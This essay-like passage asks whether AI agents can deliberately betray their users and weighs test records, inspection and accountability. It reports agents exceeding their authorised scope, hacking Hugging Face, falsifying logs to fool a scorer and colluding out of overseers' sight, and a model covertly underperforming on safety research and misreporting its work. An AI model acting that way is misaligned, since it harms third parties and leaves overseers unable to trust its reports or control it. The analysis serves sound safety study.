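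Schneier holds that AI systems have no agency and that some human is always responsible for what they do, though he allows that this may change. He is right that the taxi company is responsible, but the software may also meet the conditions for acting deliberately. If the company gave the taxi a fixed list of long routes, only the company chose them. If the software compares fares itself, it may find detours that nobody at the company thought of. An inspector could read the list but would have to test the software to find out what it does.

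The passenger and the taxi company would disagree about whether the double agent has failed. It does what its owner specified, but Avižienis and colleagues say that a service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. They admit that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson describes a flaw that its author can hide from everyone who reads the program. A compiler turns source code, which people write and read, into the binary code that a computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program for the Unix operating system, it produced a version that accepted a secret password as well as the user's real one, which let him log in as any user.

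Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever someone compiled it. He could then delete them from the source. The binary compiler would still insert them in each new version of itself, and each new version would still add the secret password to the login program. A careful programmer could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong.

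Thompson observes that people would call it a bug if the compiler had miscompiled the login program by accident, but it is a Trojan horse because he did it deliberately. The code could be the same in either case, though a secret password that works on every account is very unlikely to appear by accident. The compiler does not meet the conditions for acting deliberately. It matches patterns in text, has no estimate of who will log in, and would keep adding the password after Thompson no longer wanted it. If Thompson had used the password against people who relied on his compiler, he would have betrayed them, but a programmer who unknowingly passed on a copy of the compiler would not have.

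Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He knew what his compiler would do, but the makers of a trained system may not know what it will do.

Suppose the makers want the taxi to drive safely and score its software on how few near misses it logs. The software finds that nothing is logged while the sensors restart, so it restarts them before overtaking on a bend. It estimates that overtaking there is dangerous, restarts the sensors because this will keep a near miss out of the log, and would leave them on if restarting them didn't affect the log. The makers intended none of this. Real systems, including the OpenAI model that extracted hidden source code during METR's tests, have done comparable things.

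Avižienis and colleagues' classification would presumably trace the problem to a non-malicious fault by the makers, who chose a bad score. That is the correct origin, but a passenger who concluded that the behaviour was an ordinary accident would wrongly expect it to be no more common when nobody is recording. The makers were careless but did not betray her, and if betrayal requires a commitment or a fit subject for blame, nobody betrayed her. The taxi still acted deliberately against her, and it seems reasonable to call this "deliberate betrayal" as long as the makers can't use the phrase to excuse themselves.

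Now suppose she asks why the sensors went off and the taxi tells her it was a routine check. The software deceives her if it gives that answer because of what she will then believe. A false answer alone does not show this, since the erratic booking assistant also got dates wrong. One sign of deception would be that the software gives a different answer when the true reason is harmless. If it says "routine check" to everyone, even in those cases, the answer is more likely an error.

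Deception is the clearest case of deliberate betrayal by a machine, because the system has to represent both what it is doing and what the passenger would think of it. Deception also makes the problem harder to correct. People who suspect a colleague of working against them can often start by asking him, but the passenger has already asked the system, and it deceived her.

### Can betrayal be an accident?

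*Demoralising Trust* argues that trust between people can fail as painfully as it does in betrayal, even when nobody has done wrong. Its main example is Andrea and Ben, two friends who confide in each other. When Andrea returns from a year abroad, Ben no longer laughs at her jokes or shares her interests, and he eventually turns down all her invitations. He has tried to save the friendship and has explained his change of heart as kindly as he can. Carrying on out of duty would be dishonest and patronising. But he has still let down her trust, because she was counting on him to keep caring about her.

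*Demoralising Trust* argues that Andrea trusted the friendship to last and did not merely hope it would, because people make plans that depend on their friends, often far into the future, and trust in a friend has no time limit. By the time Andrea realises she should stop trusting Ben, her earlier trust has already been disappointed. This seems right about close friends, though it means some trust is bound to be disappointed if people change enough.

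Ben's case is one of three kinds of innocent disappointment. In the second, the trustor makes an excusable mistake, such as expecting a housemate to clean the bathroom as usual because she doesn't know he has had to leave town. In the third, the trustee has a more urgent reason to do something else, such as a family emergency. Ben differs from the housemate because his reasons for doing what Andrea trusted him to do disappeared with the friendship, and nothing more urgent came up.

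Strictly, this does not show that betrayal can be an accident. *Demoralising Trust* treats betrayal as a wrong, and says Andrea's loss can hurt as much but without the consolation of being able to complain. It also separates betrayal from culpable negligence, as when someone forgets to accompany a relative to a hospital appointment. The relative might well call this a betrayal, and correcting her would be pedantic. She could fittingly resent the person who forgot, because he owed it to her to remember, even though he did not choose to leave her alone.

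The argument covers only trust between people, and it relies on commitments that machines may not have. But a person who has confided in a chatbot for a year and finds it changed after an update could have an experience like Andrea's. One difference is that Ben's feelings simply faded, whereas a company decided to release the update. If the company made the chatbot less attentive in order to save money, the user has someone to complain to. If the change was an unforeseen effect of fixing a security problem, she is closer to Andrea's position.

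A person whose smoke alarm catches fire might also feel betrayed, because the alarm caused the harm it was supposed to protect her from. Nguyen would find this feeling less strange than Baier would, since he thinks that even the ground can betray someone. We can call such cases non-deliberate betrayal if the feeling is fitting, or at least if people have it. But the feeling is poor evidence of how the harm came about. People can feel betrayed when nobody acted against them, as the owner of the smoke alarm does, and they can also fail to feel betrayed when somebody did, like the traveller who slept well in the sponsored hotel.

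### Does it matter whether a person decides?

Economists have tried to measure how much more people dislike a loss that someone chooses than one that comes from chance. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an experiment in which a first player could take a risk or accept a certain payoff of $10 each for themselves and a second player. The risk led either to $15 each or to $8 for the first player and $22 for the second. In the trust game, the second player chose between these two outcomes. In the "risky dictator" game, the outcome depended on chance, but the second player still received the money. A third version also depended on chance but had no second player.

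The researchers asked first players for the minimum chance of getting the $15 at which they would take the risk. A player took the risk if the actual chance was at least that high and got the $10 otherwise, so he had no reason to misstate his minimum. The average minimum was 54 per cent when a person decided the outcome, 32 per cent when chance decided it for two players, and 37 per cent when chance decided it for one.

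These minimums can be turned into a rough price for being let down. If a player is just willing to take a risk with probability *p* of the good outcome, then

p = (S − B) / (G − B)

where *S*, *G* and *B* are what the sure, good and bad outcomes are worth to him. Someone who cared only about his average winnings would require (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 29 per cent, which happens to be the share of second players who chose to split the money equally. Suppose, a little crudely, that we treat each average as one person's answer and that the $10 and $15 are worth their face value. A minimum of 54 per cent then implies that the bad outcome felt like receiving about $4.10, and a minimum of 32 per cent implies about $7.60. By this calculation, losing the money to a person rather than to chance cost about $3.50 extra.

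Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the extra cost a betrayal cost. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that people generally demanded better odds from a person than from chance.

"Betrayal" is a strong word for what happened in these games, because the players were anonymous strangers and the second player had made no promise. On Hawley's account, there may have been no commitment to break. Bohnet and Zeckhauser accept that their figures alone don't rule out other explanations, since people may dislike giving up control, judging a stranger's character, or owing their money to another person's kindness. They favour betrayal partly because employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who take a high wage and then shirk, which a dislike of losing control would not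 explain.

The measure may also be unreliable. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people state lower minimums when they face worse prospects, although a minimum is supposed to show which odds a player would accept, not which he expects. If first players expected strangers to be more generous than an unseen lottery, they might have stated higher minimums for strangers even if they had no particular fear of betrayal. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, may also have influenced their answers. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) say it has been shown to reduce trust.

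Butler and Miller tested whether people object to another player's intentions or just to giving up control. They randomly assigned 158 students in Milan to four versions of a game, with the same payoffs in euros. In one, the other player chose the outcome directly. In two others, he picked one of 17 cells without seeing which outcome it contained, and in one of these he did not know he was playing a game. In the last, a random device picked the cell.

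| What settled the outcome | Average minimum chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|
| A person who chose it directly | 54% |
| A person who knew the stakes but could not see what the cells contained | 37% |
| A person who picked a cell without knowing there was a game | 50% |
| A random device | 47% |

Students were much more willing to depend on a player who knew the stakes but could not foresee what his choice would do. This supports the idea that people object to being at the mercy of someone who can knowingly choose the bad outcome. If they simply disliked handing control to another person, the first three figures should have been about equal and all well above the fourth.

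But that idea doesn't explain why they preferred this player to the random device by ten percentage points, when neither could knowingly choose anything. Butler and Miller had predicted the opposite and turned to research on stereotypes for an explanation afterwards. The gap between a person who chose directly and the device was only seven points, compared with 22 in the original experiment, and was barely significant on a one-sided test. Butler and Miller suggest that part of the original gap may have come from how the experimenters presented chance. With about 40 students in each version, the order of the four figures could well change if the experiment were repeated.

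An earlier study by Humphrey and Mondorf found that people disliked ceding control just as much when the other player could not intend the outcome. The outcome depended on whether the other player correctly guessed whether the first player's year of birth was odd or even. Butler and Miller object that students in the same university year might guess this better than chance, so the first player may have thought the outcome was partly intended.

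None of these games included a machine that chooses an outcome because of its results. If Butler and Miller are right about foresight, people might demand better odds from a taxi that compares fares than from one with an old map, but this would need testing. Wacquez and colleagues report that people react to some robot failures much as they react to broken trust between humans, although failures of competence and of integrity may affect people somewhat differently. They caution that much of this research uses scripted situations, often shown as online videos, so it may not predict how people respond to a robot they live with.

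Aimone and Houser (2012) kept the probability of betrayal fixed and found that people invested about a third less when they might learn that the other player had betrayed them. This helps to answer the objection that people were only reacting to different odds. It also suggests that much of what they wanted to avoid was knowing they had been betrayed. The passenger may not much mind paying the extra £8 every week if she assumes that her taxi has an old map.

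## Can a good record rule out deliberate betrayal?

After a thousand rides by the shortest route, a passenger has good evidence that her taxi's map is up to date. If the map lacked a bridge, she would probably have found out by now, because the error would affect rides no matter who the passenger was. She has much less evidence about whether the software would lengthen a ride to raise the fare. It may have taken the short route every time because a detour would have earned too little, or because she was watching the road.

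Past performance is a good guide when a system's failures don't depend on what failing would achieve. Testers can estimate how often a system misreads dates, for example, by running enough trials. But a trustee who intends to betray the trustor also chooses when to do it, and he has reason to choose an occasion unlike those in his record. His record then contains only occasions when he gained more by doing what he was trusted to do, so it isn't a fair sample of what he would do.

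A clean record rules out some bad trustees. A shop assistant who steals whenever he is alone with the till will soon have a bad record. But a clean record can't distinguish an honest assistant from one who is waiting to steal until the week before Christmas, when the till is full.

### Cashing in a reputation

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. The other person can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or performing useful services. The theory explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, and it also describes when he benefits from exploiting that reputation.

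A simplified example with invented figures shows the reasoning. Suppose the small firm's payments agent might be a friend, which wants the suppliers paid, or an enemy, which wants the money for itself. The firm will replace it after the first theft. Let *g* be what an enemy could take today, and *V* what it expects to gain by keeping the firm's trust. It steals when

g > V

If *V* is £50,000, an enemy will pay every smaller invoice as promptly as a friend would. The firm's books will look the same with either agent, however many years they cover.

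The firm could start the agent on small payments and raise the limit as its record grows. This exposes an impatient enemy while little money is at risk. But a patient one will behave well to get the limit raised, so the firm will eventually trust it with the large payment it has been waiting for.

*V* can also fall. If the firm announces that it will switch to another agent next month, an enemy has little future income to protect and may steal a payment the same size as ones it has left alone for years. So good conduct in the middle of a long arrangement is weak evidence that the agent will behave well at the end.

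### Three explanations of a clean record

Suppose a firm tests a system that may be sound, careless or strategic. A strategic system performs as well as a sound one until the stakes rise, then acts against the firm. The firm starts with the (invented) probabilities in the second column and runs 1,000 trials without seeing a failure.

| Kind of system | Probability before testing | Failure rate in tests | Probability after 1,000 clean trials |
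|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.01% | 98.9% |
| Careless | 9% | 1% | 0.0005% |
| Strategic | 1% | 0.01% | 1.1% |

The last column can be worked out by considering 10,000 such systems, of which 9,000 are sound, 900 careless and 100 strategic. A sound or strategic system's chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. A careless system's chance is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. So about 8,143 sound systems and 90 strategic ones pass, and probably no careless ones. A system that has passed therefore has a 90/(8,143 + 90) chance of being strategic, or about 1.1 per cent.

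The tests have almost ruled out carelessness, but they have made the strategic explanation slightly more likely, because the careless systems have dropped out of the comparison. More tests of the same kind won't help, because sound and strategic systems are equally likely to pass each one. The odds stay at 90 to 1 in favour of a sound system, and after a million clean trials the probability of a strategic one would still be 1.1 per cent.

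How much the firm gains from the 1,000 clean trials depends on the job. Suppose a strategic system always betrays the firm on a high-stakes job, while the other two kinds fail there as often as they do in tests. The trials reduce the chance of failure on a routine job from about 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but on a high-stakes job the chance rises slightly, from 1.10 per cent to 1.11 per cent. The rule of three, which puts the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, is correct for jobs like those in the tests, but the high-stakes job isn't one of them.

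All this depends on the 1 per cent the firm started with. If it had started with one in a million, it would have ended with about 1.1 in a million and could have ignored the risk. The firm has to get that starting figure from somewhere other than the trials.

### Should anyone take the strategic explanation seriously?

Someone could claim that anything with a good record is only waiting for an opportunity to betray the people who trust it. This explanation of a good record deserves weight only if the system can tell a real opportunity from a test and has some aim that betrayal would serve. People rightly do not suspect bridges of this, because a bridge cannot tell who is crossing it and has nothing to gain from collapsing.

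A good record could also come from an opportunist, which, unlike an enemy with a long plan, doesn't think ahead. It works honestly whenever honest work will succeed, and cheats when it won't and it expects to get away with cheating. Its record may be spotless if every job so far could be done honestly, so it raises much the same problem for anyone deciding whether to trust it. But a tester can provoke it into cheating by setting a task that it can't complete within the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI did this by accident, on a very large scale.

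### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, learned in six days at OpenAI.

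OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an internal research model, and about one in twenty was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents on the board soon worked out what the flags were, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the logs of their actions and fail them for using the wrong method. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face's servers mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk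 and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to data after a fellow agent objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

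Concealment was common, but mostly aimed at machines. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. When agents explained why they wanted to falsify the logs, it was always to fool the scorer. They also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The clearest examples were the harmless-sounding labels agents attached to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face.

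These agents seem to meet the conditions for acting deliberately. They worked out what an action would lead to, chose it for that reason, and sometimes changed course when they expected a different result. Their behavior fits opportunism much better than a betrayal planned long in advance, since they broke the rules within hours of getting stuck and wrote down why.

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed. If its summaries were too charitable, the agents behaved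 worse than the published account suggests.

### Did the agents betray anyone?

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, rejects the claim that the model "went rogue". He argues that the system "did not abandon its assigned objective", but kept pursuing it after the barriers around the system had failed. OpenAI had told it to hack, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that didn't hold. On this reading, the agents betrayed nobody, because they did what they were built and instructed to do, though in a place where nobody wanted it done.

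Several facts support this view. The agents had no evident grudge against Hugging Face. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught them to cooperate with other agents in some circumstances, which might explain why they joined in so readily. Hugging Face had also never relied on them for anything, so the harm they did to it was not a betrayal.

OpenAI depended on them for an honest measurement of what they could do. Whether they kept to their assigned objective depends on how one describes it. If the objective was to get a passing score, they pursued it persistently. But their instructions were to break in through one particular weakness, and they discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. Similarly, if a manager asks for a bridge inspection and an employee forges the report because he can't reach the bridge, he has kept to his objective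 only if it is described as handing in a report.

Some agents abandoned the objective of passing and volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. In one case, another agent pressed a reluctant volunteer to honour its commitment, arguing that the information would save hundreds. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may not have believed they were giving up much. Still, an agent that wrecks its own attempt to help agents with other tasks isn't only trying to complete its own task.

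Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the problem might be simpler, and that a system trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to hide information or influence its evaluator. The two views are compatible. If the reader is right, we can explain the attack without supposing that the agents disliked their makers, but we should expect the same conduct wherever passing the check is easier than doing the job.

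The right repair depends on which reading is correct. If the agents entered a badly secured network merely because they were pursuing a badly chosen goal, then giving them tasks they can complete and strengthening the barriers should prevent most of the trouble. If they are generally ready to deceive whatever checks their work, they will do so in accounting and medicine too. The investigation couldn't settle the question, because its agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should cover both and, according to The Decoder, accepts that it might take weeks or months.

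### What other tests found

There have been other cases besides the attack. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases* describes cases OpenAI disclosed in which models invented data, concealed mismatches or tried to evade oversight.

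A model's record can depend heavily on who collects it, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company says it is also better at staying within its authorised scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations the UK's AI Security Institute published later, Astra made an unauthorised attack on software that others depend on in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Astra sometimes did this after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope, and sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers.

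The tests used different tasks, and the institute ran its own without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so both sets of figures could be right. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was the safer model, while one who saw only the institute's would have concluded the opposite.

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The testing worked as it should, since the company found the fault before customers did. The results are also evidence that this model, at least, was not waiting for a later chance to betray its users, because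 a model doing that would have tried to pass the tests.

The repair is harder to assess. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions and reward it for correct behaviour during training. This may remove the disposition to deceive, or it may teach the model which deceptions testers notice. Test results would improve in either case. As with the imagined batch of 10,000 systems, repeated testing and retraining remove whatever fails visibly and keep everything else.

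*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a finding from November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that Astra did poor work on safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two. Most of Astra's gap remained after the researchers excluded the runs in which it openly refused or wrote down a decision to hold back.

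This looks a lot like the strategic system, which does good work except where it matters most. Yet Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing outright. Safety research often involves material that a model has learned to avoid, such as ways of making other models misbehave. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation, though a strategic system could presumably react the same way. Inc. Russia adds that OpenAI found an evaluation tool that had favoured covert over open refusal, so training may have rewarded the habit by accident.

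If Williams is right, Astra did not deliberately betray anyone, but its good average record was still misleading. A researcher who judged Astra by its general coding record would have expected too much of it on safety research, and might have blamed a poor result on the difficulty of the problem.

Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (December 2026), the most recent comparison, reports how often various models gamed a test instead of doing the task, as measured by the security company Gray Swan. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone choosing between these models has a good reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats often and openly. The low figures are evidence against opportunism in situations like the 25 that Gray Swan tested, but not against a model that behaves well while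 waiting for a chance to betray its users, because it would also have scored close to zero.

The strategic explanation therefore deserves some weight for present systems, but some forms of it have more support than others. Opportunism has been observed, and 1 per cent looks too low as a starting figure for AI agents with wide access and tasks they may be unable to complete honestly. The findings include no example of a system keeping a clean record in order to betray someone later, though they do show some of the behaviour this would involve, such as knowingly breaking rules and hiding it from a checker. It would be hard to defend any particular figure for this kind of betrayal, including zero.

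### What could tell a sound system from a strategic one?

Evidence changes the odds between the two explanations according to how likely each makes it:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if strategic) / P(evidence if sound)

A strategic system and a sound one are equally likely to pass an ordinary trial, so even a million clean trials provide no evidence of which one we have. A useful test is one that a strategic system is less likely to pass than a sound system.

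**Inspection** means examining how a system reaches its decisions instead of the results. Much of what we know about the Hugging Face attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The agents planned to falsify records of their actions but showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

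Investigators can't rely on this candour. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than Sol's. In some tests Astra evaded monitoring by deliberately underperforming, though much of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." The safety-research tasks support this, since most of the sessions in which Astra did badly contained no obvious decision to do so.

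Even a good inspection method would leave doubts. Suppose an inspection raises an alarm for 90 per cent of strategic systems and 5 per cent of sound ones. If there is no alarm, the chance that the system is strategic falls from 1.1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, a far larger drop than any number of ordinary trials could produce. If there is an alarm, the chance rises only to about 17 per cent, so the system is still probably sound. And if the developers respond by retraining the system until the alarm stops, the absence of an alarm is then much weaker evidence that the system is sound.

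Another approach is to examine incentives. Sobel's trustee betrays when there is something to gain, so one can ask what a system would gain by acting against its user. This doesn't require catching it in the act. Anyone who had known that many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and that the agents expected a scorer to check their method, could have predicted attempts to fool the scorer. Likewise, if an evaluation tool favors covert refusals, that is a reason to expect them.

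Developers know what they rewarded, but not what goals the system developed as a result. An analyst who assumed that each agent's goal was to pass its own task would not have predicted that some would sacrifice their runs for the others. When we consider a human employee's motives, we can start with wages, reputation and fear of prison. It is much less clear where to start with a machine, so an argument that it has nothing to gain by betrayal is no more reliable than the guess about its goals.

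**How a system behaves when it believes it is unobserved** is the most direct evidence, because a strategic system would then have no reason to delay a betrayal. Testers can stage an opportunity, such as an unguarded payment, and see whether the system takes it. But they need to know whether the system believes it is unobserved. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as one limit on what Astra's alignment results show. A system that suspects a test may behave well to pass it, or behave badly because it thinks the victims aren't real. The AI Security Institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced Astra's attacks, so the 29.2 per cent figure might overstate or understate what it would do to a real company.

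The value of staged opportunities depends on how a strategic system recognises them. Suppose a firm stages fifty, and a strategic system independently recognises each as a test 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the opportunity. The chance that it passes all fifty is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, so fifty clean results would reduce the firm's 1.1 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. But all fifty may share a sign that they are tests, such as the lack of any complaint from a real supplier about a missing payment. If there is an even chance that a strategic system has noticed such a sign, fifty clean results only halve the 1.1 per cent, and another fifty would hardly reduce it further.

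## What is accountability, and what does it do for trust?

A firm that hires a bookkeeper can't tell from her record whether she is honest or waiting to steal a larger payment. Most firms therefore have an accountant check the books, ask the bookkeeper to explain anything odd, and make it clear that she will lose her job if she steals. These arrangements make her accountable and can protect the firm even if she is dishonest. If the firm gives her job to an AI agent, it keeps only some of this protection.

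### Explanations, questions and consequences

"Accountability" has many meanings. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, mention a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many later writers have used this definition.

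The forum can be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. In the firm, the bookkeeper is the actor and the accountant is the forum. Suppose the accountant finds that £10,000 has gone to an account he doesn't recognise. The bookkeeper tells him it belongs to a new supplier. He asks for the invoice, decides that she forged it, and reports her to the directors, who dismiss her. Bovens allows the forum to leave the penalty to someone else, since public auditors often expose waste but leave it to parliament to act.

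If the firm published its books instead, it would be transparent, but the bookkeeper would not be accountable, because nobody in particular would have to read them and she would owe no reader an explanation. Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires possible consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks they are not, because he sees no difference between having to account for something and merely offering information about it unless a sanction is possible. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanction", because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get a complaint put right, and a forum may also approve of what the actor did. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself on television.

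Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions as a consequence. The firm's payments agent might therefore seem accountable already, because the accountant can ask it to explain a payment, judge the explanation and cancel the payment. One could object that the agent has no *obligation* to explain, and answers only because its makers built it to. Whether this objection holds depends on whether a machine can have obligations, which is as hard to settle as whether it can make commitments. A more useful question for the firm is what accountability is supposed to do, and how much of that the agent can provide.

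### What accountability does

Accountability has three functions. *Answerability* gives the forum reasons for what happened. *Deterrence* gives the actor a reason to behave well in the first place, because it expects consequences. *Repair* puts right the harm and makes it less likely to happen again.

A machine can be partly answerable. The payments agent can log every payment and the invoice behind it, and can answer questions about a two-year-old payment that the bookkeeper may have forgotten. Either of them might give a false explanation, but the accountant can check it against the log.

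The agent can also do some of the repair. Cranefield and Oren take four remedies from work on public services: correcting the failure, paying compensation, sanctioning those responsible, and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, it may be able to recall the money and pay the right one. It can't compensate anyone, because it owns nothing. It can promise not to repeat the mistake, but the firm would do better to ask the agent's makers what they have changed.

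Deterrence is different, because it works only on an actor that has something to lose.

### How large must a sanction be?

Suppose the bookkeeper could steal an amount *g*, the chance that the accountant catches her is *p*, and getting caught would cost her *S*. On average she gains *g* − *pS* from the theft, so if she cares only about money she will hold back when

g < p × S

If *g* is £10,000 and *p* is 0.2, *S* must exceed £50,000. Repaying the money accounts for £10,000 of that, so the other £40,000 would have to come from losing her salary and her good name, or from a fine. If the accountant checked more often and *p* rose to 0.4, *S* would only have to exceed £25,000.

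No sanction can take more from her than she has. If the most she could lose is worth £20,000, then with *p* at 0.2 the threat deters thefts of up to £4,000. A sensible firm would ask for a second signature on anything larger.

If *S* is zero, *pS* is zero too, however good the accountant is. Even certain detection would not deter an agent that has nothing to lose, so its good conduct depends wholly on how it tends to act when it could gain by acting otherwise. The accountant is still useful because he can stop a payment before the money leaves. But if he stops only one diverted payment in five, an agent set on diverting money will succeed with the other four, and being stopped once gives it no reason to give up.

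*S* may not be exactly zero. Sobel's model implies that a disloyal agent with plans for the future loses something when the firm replaces it, so replacement is a sanction for that agent. An agent whose aims end with the current batch of invoices loses nothing, and the firm may not know which kind of agent it has. Proposals to give machines something to lose are attempts to raise *S*.

A larger sanction also makes hiding more attractive. Suppose *S* is £60,000, so that the expected loss is £12,000 and a £10,000 theft doesn't pay. If the bookkeeper learns to forge invoices well enough to cut *p* to 0.05, the expected loss falls to £3,000 and the theft pays again. The firm would then need a sanction of more than £200,000 to deter her. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face reacted in much the same way to a check they expected, by trying to find ways to fool it. Giving machines more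 to lose without getting better at catching them could therefore make them more deceptive.

### Which assumptions does deterrence support?

The calculation above concerns deliberate betrayal, but a sanction can also make someone more careful. If taking care costs the bookkeeper *e* and lowers her chance of a mistake by *m*, a purely selfish bookkeeper will take care when

e < m × p × S

Suppose checking an account number takes £2 worth of an employee's time and cuts the chance of paying the wrong account from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If every mistake is discovered, *p* is 1, and any sanction above about £222 makes the check worthwhile for her. A written warning might be enough. So a sanction far too small to prevent a large theft can still improve reliability.

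Accountability does very little to improve capability. If an invoice is in Portuguese and the bookkeeper doesn't read Portuguese, no effort she makes this afternoon will change her chance of getting it right, so *m* is zero and no sanction is large enough. Over a longer period, the threat of a sanction might lead her to take lessons or turn the work down, which would help a little.

A machine does not need sanctions to be reliable, because engineers can set the agent to check each account number twice. They can also test its capability directly. A good record gives the least support to the assumption that the machine will not deliberately act against the firm. People rely most on deterrence for that assumption, but a machine with nothing to lose cannot be deterred, so the firm has neither deterrence nor strong evidence from the record.

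### Assurance and trust

Toshio and Midori Yamagishi (1994) distinguish trust from *assurance*, which is confidence that someone's incentives will lead them to cooperate. Directors who know that the bookkeeper would lose £60,000 by stealing have assurance without needing an opinion of her character. The Yamagishis define trust as a tendency to think well of someone's intentions when information about that person is incomplete. They used the distinction to explain why American survey respondents expressed more trust in people generally than Japanese respondents did. They suggested that people who deal mostly with long-standing partners have plenty of assurance, and so have less need to think well of strangers.

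Assurance can also come from constraints. If the payments agent cannot send more than £500 without the accountant's approval, the directors can be confident that it won't steal £10,000 in one go, whatever its character. This assurance holds even if the agent has nothing to lose, but only as long as the limit works. OpenAI had this kind of assurance about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the containment failed.

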